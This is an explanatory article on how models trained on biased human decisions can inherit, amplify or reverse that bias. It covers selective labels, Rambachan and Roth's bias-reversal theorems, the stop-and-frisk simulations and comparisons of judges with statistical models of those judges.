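# Training models on biased human judgments and whether they inherit, amplify or reduce the bias

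## What it means for a label to be biased

Many machine-learning models learn from decisions people made, such as whom a company hired, what value an appraiser put on a house, or which comments a reviewer marked as abusive. If those people treated one group worse than another, their decisions reflect that bias, and a model trained on them may copy, amplify or reduce it. Which of these happens depends on what the model learned to predict, and can also depend on how the bias is measured.

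Most such models come from supervised learning, which builds a model from examples. Each example pairs a description of a case (the inputs) with an answer (the label). For a loan, the inputs might be income, debts and years in the current job, and the label might be "approved". A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible over thousands of examples. The finished model then predicts labels for new cases. Training doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so the model learns to match the wrong ones too.

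### Decisions, outcomes and noise

A decision label records what a person decided, such as "hired" or an appraised value. An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower repaid. *Getting Fairness Right* (Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki, 2020) treats repayment as an indisputable fact, like a thermometer reading, and warns that labels taken from historical decisions may contain human bias.

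Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the correct one that depends on the group a case belongs to. The correct label depends on what the user wants to know, so a label can accurately record an event and still be biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives two examples. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but arrest data only record whom the police caught, and in a heavily policed district it takes fewer offences to build up the same arrest record. Medical spending is a biased measure of how sick patients are, because patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients who see doctors often.

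Noise is inconsistency that favours no group, such as a teacher giving the same essay a 6 before lunch and an 8 after it. If the teacher takes off half a point whenever the name at the top looks foreign, that is bias. Noise can be large even among professionals. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak about insurance underwriters whose executives expected them to differ by about 10% on the same case. They actually differed by about 55%. Kahneman defines bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, so an organisation can lower its total error by reducing either one.

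Noise and bias affect a model trained on the judgments differently, because noise tends to cancel over many examples and shared bias does not. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works this out for panels of human judges, modeling each score as the sum of the candidate's true quality, a lasting bias and a new random error each time. If the biases of *k* judges correlate at ρ, averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging the scores of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges with similar training, at ρ = 0.9, reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent judges would. Their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel is more consistent than any one member but almost as biased.

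Fitting a model to thousands of labels has a similar effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) draws the same contrast for models that outline objects in images, which tolerate noisy labels well but are sensitive to even modest levels of label bias. Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on who judges whom. A reviewer who is strict with everybody adds only noise if files are assigned at random, but if that reviewer mostly sees files from one group, the strictness becomes label bias.

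### Two routes into the data

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 people in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay. Past reviewers approved all 50 qualified people in A but only 40 in B, and they approved nobody unqualified. Their only errors were rejecting 10 qualified people in B.

If the lender trains a model on the decision label "approved", those 10 people enter the data as rejections, and the model learns from these wrong labels what a bad applicant looks like.

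The lender could train on the outcome label "repaid" instead. Every label would then be correct, but the 10 people would have none because they never got a loan to repay. This is the selective labels problem: an outcome exists only for the cases a person chose to approve, search or hire. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant.

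Missing outcomes distort a model's testing as well as its training. The lender's files hold 90 loans, all repaid. A rule that approved all 200 applicants would be right about all 90 of those borrowers but wrong about 100 of the 200 applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy computed only on observed outcomes may misrepresent how well an algorithm performs.

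The gap in the records also affects only one kind of disagreement between the model and the reviewers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, the repayment records showed whether it was right. Where it was more lenient, there was no loan to record. In the example, a model that approved the 10 rejected people in B would be correcting the reviewers' bias, but that is the one change the lender cannot check from its files. The records are consistent with all 10 repaying, in which case the model makes 10 fewer mistakes than the reviewers did, and with all 10 defaulting, in which case it makes 10 more.

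Both routes can operate together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar et al., 2022) describes a university that wants to admit students by their potential. It sees grades only for the students it admitted, and discrimination may leave students of equal potential with unequal grades. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu et al., 2023) separates the two problems by whether the decision affects the outcome. Wrong labels can occur in any task, including rating comments for toxicity, but selective labels arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as with a loan or a medical treatment.

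### Inherit, amplify, reduce

The reviewers approved 50 people in one group and 40 in the other, a gap of 10, although equal numbers deserved approval. A model trained on their decisions inherits the bias if its own gap is also 10, amplifies it if the gap is larger, and reduces it if the gap is smaller, provided that the reviewers and the model are measured against the same benchmark. The table shows four possible models. Each approves only qualified people and agrees with the reviewers as often as its number of approvals allows.

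| Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Effect on the bias | Agrees with past decisions | Agrees with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | inherits | 200 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | amplifies | 190 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | reduces | 195 of 200 | 195 of 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | reduces to nothing | 190 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The model that doubles the bias and the model that removes it each agree with the past decisions in 190 of 200 cases. An engineer who had only the labels would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and would choose the model in the first row over both.

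Whether a model looks biased depends on the benchmark. Measured against the truth, the first model wrongly rejects 10 people in B. Measured against the past decisions, it makes no errors, and the perfectly accurate model appears to favour B by 10 approvals. For houses, researchers often use a third benchmark, the market price, as in the appraisal gap (a home's appraised value minus its contract price). This helps to judge an appraiser, but buyers set the price. If they pay less for the same house in one neighbourhood than in another, a model that predicts every price exactly will reproduce that discount.

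The size of the gap can mislead too. Suppose the reviewers had been careless with group B rather than strict, approving 10 unqualified people and only 40 of the 50 qualified ones. Each group would then have 50 approvals and the gap would be zero, even though the reviewers had made 20 mistakes, all in group B. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, uses a method from psychology to separate strictness from carelessness in people who label posts. The method estimates the threshold a labeler applies to a group's posts separately from how well the labeler tells violating posts from harmless ones.

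All of this assumes that 50 people in each group were qualified. If only 40 in B had been qualified, the same 50 and 40 approvals would have been correct. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, purely observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Some researchers therefore rely on an assumption. Rateike and colleagues, for instance, assume that potential is equal across groups. Others collect better information. Bakalar and colleagues have an expert in the written policy judge a subset of posts again and treat the expert's answer as the truth. In both cases, the finding of bias depends on the assumption or the expert being right.

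### Right about the label, wrong about the world

Models are usually tested on held-out data, where a high score shows that the model predicts its label well. Guerdan and colleagues stress that this does not suffice to show that it validly predicts what people care about. They recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which people imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what concerns remain. A model that perfectly predicted past loan approvals, for example, would reproduce every unfair refusal in the records. A held-out test set would not expose these errors, because it normally comes from the same records and shares their bias.

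Adding information to a model can improve its predictions of a biased label while making its predictions of the truth worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated people whose arrests depended both on their behaviour and on how heavily the police patrolled their neighbourhood. They trained one model to predict future arrests from past arrests alone, and another from past arrests and neighbourhood. The second model always predicted arrests better, but it predicted offending worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again but still more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood therefore raises that person's predicted risk, when an accurate prediction of offending would lower it.

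The crime data in that exercise are synthetic, so the exercise shows what can happen rather than how often it happens. The same researchers found a similar pattern in a dataset built to mimic real patient records. They trained two models to predict medical costs, and the one that wasn't given past costs or demographic details identified more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients, and both results held at every programme size they tried.

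### Why deleting the group variable is not enough

Hiding group membership from a model often fails to remove the bias, because other inputs can indicate the group. A first name suggests gender, and a postcode may suggest race. Researchers call such inputs proxies. If past reviewers marked down group B, a model trained on their judgments can lower its predictions for traits that B's members tend to share, even if group membership is not one of its inputs.

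Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how biased labels affect models that aren't given the group variable. They took standard datasets, left that variable out of the inputs, and changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. They then tested the models on the original labels, comparing the share of positive cases that each model found in each group. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the gap between men and women rose from 8 percentage points to 21 in a model that predicts high income, and from 1 point to 9 in a model that reads chest X-rays. The remaining inputs identified gender almost perfectly in the X-rays and very well in the income data. In a set of employment records where the inputs revealed race only weakly, the gap between racial groups stayed at 5 points. But as the researchers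 flipped more labels, the employment model missed more positive cases in the advantaged group as well.

These figures also show that a model's gap can be about as large as the one planted in its labels without all of it being inherited from them. Flipping a fifth of one group's positives puts a 20-point gap into the labels, and the income model trained on them has a 21-point gap. The same model trained on the unaltered labels already has an 8-point gap, so the planted bias added only 13 points. This comparison requires unaltered labels, which seldom exist outside an experiment.

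### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on what trained models do with human bias avoids some of these difficulties but not others. Theory can show which assumptions lead a model to copy the bias and which produce a bias reversal, where more bias against a group in the human decisions makes the model more favourable to that group. Comparisons of judges with statistical models of the same judges isolate the effect of removing noise. Laboratory experiments supply a known truth, but their cases are artificial. In home valuation, sale prices provide an independent benchmark, and field experiments in hiring can reveal outcomes for applicants the usual process would have rejected. Records of working systems and audits of annotators show bias under real conditions, but rarely come with gold-standard labels, which are expensive and trusted to be correct. Tests of correction methods show how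 much of the damage those methods can undo without gold-standard labels.

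## When theory predicts inherited bias and when it predicts the reverse

"Bias in, bias out" is the usual shorthand for the expectation that a model trained on prejudiced decisions will inherit the prejudice. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), a widely cited law paper, warns that imperfect data can allow algorithms to inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) checked this expectation with a mathematical model of police searches. It held for some labels, but another produced bias reversal, in which more prejudice made the trained model more lenient.

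### A model of biased searches

In Rambachan and Roth's model, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. Four variables describe each pedestrian. X is the recorded features, such as age, gender, and the time and place of the stop. U is what the officer notices but nobody records, such as the person's behavior. R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not.

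The officer combines X, U and R into an estimate of the chance that the person is carrying something, written E[Y | X, U, R]. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and every search costs c, so an unbiased officer searches whenever the estimated chance is at least c. A biased officer gains an extra τ from searching a Black pedestrian, and therefore searches when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, officers search white pedestrians who seem at least 30% likely to be carrying contraband and Black pedestrians who seem at least 20% likely. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). The decision-maker acts as if treating one group worse brought an extra reward. The reason may be dislike, but a mistaken belief about the group or a real difference in costs would fit the same formula.

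A data scientist then gets the records, which contain X and R but not U. They show Y only for people the police searched, so this is a selective labels problem. Let S be 1 for a person the police searched and 0 for everyone else. Rambachan and Roth consider three things the data scientist could train a model to predict:

- Y, using only the people the police searched. This is an outcome label.
- S, using everybody. This is a decision label.
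- Y × S, using everybody. This label is 1 only if the police searched the person and found something, so it fills in every missing outcome with a zero. Some medical models do the same when they count untested patients as healthy.

As the police become more biased against Black pedestrians, a model that predicts Y gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores, while a model that predicts S or Y × S gives them higher ones. Rambachan and Roth call the second result inheritance, meaning only that the model's predictions move in the same direction as the human bias. The model's gap between groups could still be larger or smaller than the officers' gap.

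### Why the outcome label reverses the bias

Take all the Black pedestrians whose records look the same, and let μ be the share of them who are carrying contraband. Officers don't treat these people alike, because U differs from person to person. One person's behaviour raises the officer's estimate above μ and another's lowers it. Call this adjustment U*, so that the officer's estimate is μ + U*. The police search when μ + U* ≥ c − τ, or equivalently when U* ≥ c − τ − μ. A model trained on the searches therefore predicts

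μ + E[U* | U* ≥ c − τ − μ].

The second term is the average adjustment among the people searched. It is never negative, because the police picked the people who looked most suspicious, so the model tends to overestimate the risk for pedestrians in general. When τ rises, the cutoff falls and the police also search people who look less suspicious. Including them lowers the average or leaves it unchanged, so the prediction for Black pedestrians falls or stays the same. The prediction for white pedestrians doesn't change, because their cutoff doesn't contain τ. If τ is as large as c, the police search every Black pedestrian, the second term disappears and the prediction equals μ.

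Prejudiced officers search more Black people who turn out to be carrying nothing, so a model trained on their search records predicts a lower risk of contraband for Black people. A program that searched everyone above a fixed predicted risk would therefore search fewer Black pedestrians if its training data came from more biased officers.

For the other two labels, the proof only requires counting. Lowering the search threshold adds people to the searched group and removes nobody, so neither the share of people searched nor the share searched and found with contraband can fall.

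A model trained on biased searches can still be unfair. The theorem only compares more bias with less, so the model could be too harsh on Black pedestrians at every value of τ. Rambachan and Roth argue that if such a model is unfair to them, a model trained on unbiased officers' searches would be at least as unfair, because it would be harsher on them and no different for anyone else.

### A hiring example

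Rambachan and Roth show that bias reversal occurs whether prejudice creates more outcome labels for the disliked group, as with a police officer, or fewer, as with a hiring manager. The prejudiced manager requires a higher estimated chance of success from the disliked group, so he hires fewer of its members, but those he hires are unusually good in ways missing from the records.

Suppose the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, look identical on paper. In both groups, their real chances of succeeding in the job are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in equal shares, and the manager can tell them apart in an interview. The manager hires anyone from A whose chance is above 0.5, but requires more than 0.7 from B.

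| What the model predicts | Trained on | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (Y) | people hired | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Being hired (S) | all applicants | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Being hired and succeeding (Y × S) | all applicants | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| True chance of success | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The manager hires applicants at 0.6 and 0.8 from group A, who average 0.7, but only those at 0.8 from group B. A model trained on these hires to predict success therefore gives B applicants a higher score (0.8) than A applicants (0.7). A firm that hired everyone with a score above 0.75 would take all the B applicants with this paper record and none of the A applicants.

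The true average is 0.5 in both groups. The prediction for B is 0.3 too high and the prediction for A is 0.2 too high, so the prediction that favours B is also less accurate. Rambachan and Roth distinguish statistical bias, which is a prediction's distance from the truth, from how favourable the prediction is to the group. In hiring, more prejudice makes predictions for the group both further from the truth and more favourable. In policing, more prejudice brings the predictions for Black pedestrians closer to the truth, because the police search them less selectively.

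The reversal also disadvantages groups that a decision-maker favours. If the manager had lowered the bar for B to 0.3, the people hired from B would have averaged 0.6, and the model would have ranked B below A. Rambachan and Roth note that a model trained on decisions made under explicit affirmative action could therefore harm the group the policy was meant to help.

Training on the decision label can amplify the bias as well as pass it on. In the example, the model that predicts hiring reproduces the manager's rates of 50% for A applicants and 25% for B applicants. If the firm then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every A applicant with this record and no B applicant with the same record, which widens the gap from 25 percentage points to 100.

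A firm might still prefer the decision label for financial reasons. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) studied a firm that has no prejudice but inherits its data from a prejudiced decision-maker. The firm treats a model's score as the applicant's chance of being qualified and hires whenever it expects a profit. In the paper's simulations, a qualified hire earns the firm 5 and an unqualified one costs it 6. A firm that believed the 0.8 in the table would expect to earn 2.8 from each B applicant it hired, but it would lose an average of 0.5 on each because only half would be qualified.

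Jin proves that expected profit from the outcome label falls steadily as the prejudice in the data rises, because inflated scores lead the firm to hire more unqualified applicants. At the extreme, every disadvantaged applicant's score approaches 1 under the outcome label and 0 under the decision label. If hiring everybody would lose money, then under some mild technical conditions the two labels are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice, and the decision label is more profitable above it. A firm choosing between these labels on profit alone would therefore pick the decision label, which inherits the bias, when its data were most prejudiced. However, Jin compares only these two options, and in heavily prejudiced data both are poor guides to who is qualified.

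### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tried out their theorems on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City programme that let police stop, question and search people on the street. The public data for 2008 to 2013 cover more than 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, for which the records show whether the police found contraband. Age, gender, build, time and location served as X. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, served as U, which the simulated police could use but the final models could not.

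They split the searches at random into two parts and fitted a model on one part to predict contraband from X, R and U. In the other part, they "undid" every search whose predicted chance of contraband fell below a threshold, treating that person as if they had never been searched. The threshold was lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones by τ. By moving the thresholds, they raised the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95% while always keeping half of the searches. For each level of bias, they trained models on the three labels and counted how many Black pedestrians fell in the riskier half of the predictions.

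All three results were in the direction the theorems predict. As τ rose, the model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among the people searched, and more when it predicted a search or a successful search.

The simulation shows that the theorems' results can hold with ordinary statistical models and a finite amount of real data. It is weaker evidence about actual policing, because the simulated police followed the threshold rule that the theory assumes, and their hidden information was a drop-down reason recorded in the database. Real officers may search for other reasons. The simulation also excluded stops that did not lead to a search.

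### What the result depends on

Changing the hiring example one assumption at a time shows how easily the reversal can disappear.

Rambachan and Roth assume that outcomes are measured without bias. Suppose instead that supervisors record a quarter of B employees' successes as failures. B's recorded success rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6, which is below A's 0.7, and the model now favours A. The same thing would happen in policing if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored evidence against white ones.

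They also assume that the discrimination is taste-based, and say that stereotypes, or judgments that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions. Imagine a manager who has no preference between the groups but reads B's interviews so badly that the impressions are worthless, and who ends up hiring half of B at random. The B employees then average 0.5 while the A employees still average 0.7, so the model ranks B lower. Rambachan and Roth do prove that bias reversal survives a certain kind of random error in the decisions, but that proof holds the noise fixed and changes only the taste for discrimination. (Noise can also be useful: they cite work by the economist Bo Cowgill showing that a model can improve on human decisions that are noisy enough.)

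The hidden features must also be informative. If interviews revealed nothing, the manager would rate everyone with this paper record 0.5 and hire either all of them or none. Any hires would then average 0.5, whatever the bar. The more of the manager's information the database contains, the less room there is for reversal.

Finally, the data scientist doesn't correct for selection. A perfect correction would give both groups their true average of 0.5, removing both the error and the reversal. But the standard remedy, giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely get hired, can't do this when selection depends on something nobody recorded. Only a quarter of the B applicants were hired, but counting each hired B applicant four times would still leave their average at 0.8. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also uses reweighting, but to correct wrong labels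 rather than selection.

The theorems describe the best predictor given unlimited data, and they apply only where the decision-maker selected at least one person. If the manager had refused to hire anyone from B below 0.9, there would be no B employees with this record. A model would have to guess B's prospects from data on other people, and the theorems don't establish which way it would err.

### When selection uses only recorded features

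In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, published two years before Rambachan and Roth's paper, Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved a theorem about selective labels that supports "bias in, bias out". The theorem applies to models that an engineer has already adjusted for fairness. A common adjustment sets a separate cutoff for each group so that the same share of deserving people in each group passes. The engineer can check this only on people whose outcomes are known, and Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the adjusted model still disadvantages the group that past decision-makers treated more harshly.

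For example, suppose the creditworthy people in groups A and B have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in equal numbers. A lender used to approve people in A with a score of at least 0.5 but required at least 0.7 from people in B. An engineer now uses the files on those loans to set cutoffs that approve half of the creditworthy people in each group. In the files, a cutoff of 0.7 does this for A, but the creditworthy B borrowers all score 0.7 or 0.8, so B's cutoff has to be 0.8. Among all applicants, the new rule approves half of the creditworthy people in A but only a quarter of those in B. A single cutoff of 0.7 would have approved half of the creditworthy people in both groups.

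Kallus and Zhou also used the stop-and-frisk data. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and set the cutoffs so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the data to resemble the city's population, the estimated share of innocent people wrongly targeted was still 11% for white New Yorkers, but rose to 14% for Black, 15% for Black Hispanic and 20% for white Hispanic New Yorkers. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped were like everybody else in their other recorded features. This is a strong assumption, because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which people who were never stopped would presumably show less often.

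The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about hidden information. When Kallus and Zhou interpret a score as a person's true chance given the records, they assume that selection depends only on recorded features. The scores are then correct, and the harm comes from comparing error rates among an unrepresentative set of people. In Rambachan and Roth's model, the scores are wrong because selection used unrecorded information, and the data scientist makes no fairness adjustment. A real lender could have both problems, with scores that are too favorable to group B and cutoffs that are too strict for it.

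### Withholding group membership

So far, Rambachan and Roth's model has had access to group membership, R. Law or company policy may forbid using R, and the effect of removing it depends on how well the remaining features predict group membership. If they predict it perfectly, the reversal remains.

If the model's inputs reveal nothing about an applicant's group, both groups get the same prediction. Suppose equal numbers of A and B applicants have the paper record in the hiring example. For every 100 in each group, the manager hires 50 from A, of whom 35 succeed, and 25 from B, of whom 20 succeed. A model that isn't given the group predicts a success rate of 55/75, or about 0.73, for everybody. If the manager had used A's lower bar for both groups, the model would have predicted 0.70. The prejudice against B has therefore raised both groups' scores equally.

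Between these extremes, the effect can go in either direction. Rambachan and Roth give the example of a feature that nearly all white pedestrians have and nearly all Black pedestrians lack. If police become more biased and start searching the few Black pedestrians who have it, these searches find less contraband, so predicted risk falls for everyone with the feature, almost all of whom are white. If the additional searches are of Black pedestrians without the feature, the lower predicted risk mostly benefits Black pedestrians.

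Proxies can let bias into a model, but here a good proxy makes the reversal possible. Rambachan and Roth conclude that allowing a model to use race may in some cases reduce racial discrimination.

### The case for "bias in, bias out"

The legal argument is strongest where the conditions for reversal fail, and there is good reason to think they often do. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a computer trained on past hiring decisions may learn to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges if the employer has consistently rejected them. The training label in this example is the employer's decision, and Rambachan and Roth's theorem also predicts inheritance for such labels. They cite several papers reporting that hiring algorithms commonly use them.

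Outcome labels don't necessarily solve the problem, because a person often has to judge the outcome too. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who rates disabled workers lower than colleagues who perform equally well. They also point out that past discrimination leaves few examples of some groups. If the older employees who excel at a job have different backgrounds from the younger majority, a model trained mostly on younger employees may not learn which older applicants are good. Rambachan and Roth's theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't account for this shortage of examples.

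In the law review article *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) explains that most tools said to predict crime actually predict arrest, so they can inherit any bias in whom the police arrest. In 2017, American police made arrests in only 45.6% of reported violent offences and 17.6% of reported property offences. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often.

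Rambachan and Roth's own theorem supports Mayson here. Leaving aside mistaken arrests, an arrest requires both an offence (Y) and a police officer who acts on it (S). A model that predicts arrest is in effect predicting Y × S, and the theorem implies that such a model inherits the bias. This result doesn't apply to the contraband label, because that label records what the police found among the people they searched, rather than whom they caught out of the whole population.

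Mayson's argument also applies when the records are free of prejudice. She compares all prediction to a mirror because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. If poverty and segregation have made some crime more common in one group, a model trained on perfect crime records would still predict more of it there. In Rambachan and Roth's formula, such a difference is part of μ, which stays the same however biased the police are, so bias reversal can't remove it. Mayson thinks going back to human judgment wouldn't remove it either, since judges also predict from the past, only less precisely. She argues that courts should stop predicting serious crime where the data can't fairly represent it, and that where the data can, the response to high risk should be support rather than detention whenever possible.

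## Comparisons of judges with statistical models of the same judges

Since the 1960s, psychologists have fit formulas to experts' ratings and used them to rate new cases in the experts' place. A formula fit only to an expert's ratings, with no data on how the cases turned out, is often more accurate than the expert. It can improve on the expert because it always gives the same answer for the same case, while a person who judges a case twice may give two different answers.

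In judgmental bootstrapping, researchers fit a statistical model to a judge's ratings and use it to rate new cases. The method is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data. Suppose an admissions officer rates 100 applicants using three recorded facts, called cues: a test score, college grades and the strength of the references. A linear regression finds the weights that most closely reproduce the officer's ratings, perhaps 0.5 for the test, 0.3 for the grades and 0.2 for the references. To rate a new applicant, the model multiplies each cue by its weight and adds the results.

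Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains how a statistical model of a clinician's judgments can be more accurate than the clinician. Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction make clinicians judge identical cases differently, and this random error can only lower their accuracy. The model is a weighted sum of scores, so it leaves out this error. But it also leaves out any useful reasoning that a weighted sum can't express, such as a rule that one high score matters only when another is low. The model is more accurate than the clinician if removing the error improves accuracy more than losing that reasoning reduces it.

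### The lens model equation

To compare the two effects, researchers run two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the judge's ratings and the other predicts the truth. The judge's accuracy, or validity, is the correlation between the ratings and the truth, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The lens model equation, named after a theory of perception and judgment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, splits this correlation into parts:

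r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's validity.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the truth is.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. Researchers usually read it as the judge's consistency, although a judge who consistently follows a complicated rule would also score below 1.
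- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge's weights resemble the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions fail to explain. It is positive when the judge notices something real that the weighted sum misses.

A model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly, so R_s becomes 1 and the part of the equation containing C disappears. The model's validity is therefore G·R_e. Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

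G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The part before the minus sign is the gain from consistency, and the part after it is the loss from ignoring what the weighted sum can't express. If C is zero, the model is more accurate than any judge who has some valid linear policy and applies it imperfectly. If C is positive, rearranging the formula shows that the model still wins as long as

C < [G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] · √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)).

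The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as R_s approaches 1, so a very consistent judge needs only a little extra insight to do better than the model.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested this on a hard diagnostic task, using data from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had been diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience used these scores to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scores.

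Of the 29 models, 86% were more accurate than the clinician they imitated. The typical model had a validity of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician (the average over all 29). These results came from a task that should have favoured the humans, because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings |
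|---|---|---|
| G (match with the best weights) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| R_e (predictability of the diagnosis) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| R_s (consistency) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C (insight beyond the weighted sum) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Judge's validity | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model's validity | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Model wins if C is below | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The typical clinician's numbers fit the equation. The model's validity, G·R_e, is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by the clinician's consistency of 0.77 gives 0.24, and the term containing C adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The total is 0.29, which differs from the reported 0.28 because of rounding and averaging over 29 people. The model gains 0.07 from consistency and loses 0.05 by ignoring the clinicians' extra insight, a net advantage of about 0.03 when calculated from unrounded figures.

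A formula can look good merely because a researcher tests it on the cases used to fit it. Goldberg therefore also fitted the models on some patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. When he used half of the patients for fitting, 86% of the models still did better than their clinicians. When he used only a tenth, or 86 patients, 72% did. The result varied from place to place. The typical model did better than the typical clinician in five of the seven groups of patients, but in one group of 181 it scored 0.07 lower.

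The clinicians lost more validity by weighting the 11 scores poorly than by applying their weights inconsistently. The typical model had a validity of 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the best possible weights. Correcting the clinicians' weights would therefore have added 0.15, about twice the 0.07 gained by removing their inconsistency. Bootstrapping removes the inconsistency but leaves the weights unchanged.

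### Why averaged judgments gain nothing

Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient and fitted a model to the averages. This time the model did slightly worse than the averages, at 0.33 against 0.35.

Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings had already removed much of the inconsistency that a model would remove. Consistency rose from 0.77 to 0.89, so the possible gain from perfect consistency fell from 0.07 to 0.04. C rose from 0.08 to 0.13, apparently because the clinicians shared some valid insight that a weighted sum couldn't express, and it became easier to detect once their individual errors had cancelled out. Leaving out this insight lowered the model's accuracy by 0.05, which was more than the 0.04 it gained from perfect consistency.

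A panel can still be less practical than a formula, because all 29 clinicians have to judge every patient. Goldberg suggests fitting a model to the panel's average judgments and using the model instead. Its validity is 0.02 lower than the panel's but still higher than the typical clinician's.

### Do the judge's weights matter?

If bootstrapping works by extracting an expert's wisdom from inconsistent behaviour, then the expert's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes reports a test of this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An "improper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights have not been fitted to the true outcomes. They may come from a model of a judge, from intuition or from a random number generator. For each of five prediction tasks, Dawes and Corrigan made 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of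 each cue so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
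| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The model of the judge was more accurate than the judge in every task. But random weights were about as accurate as the judge's weights in two tasks, clearly more accurate in another two, and clearly less accurate only for the ellipses. Equal weights were more accurate than the judge's weights in every task.

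This happens because sums of the same cues tend to be similar even when their weights differ. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

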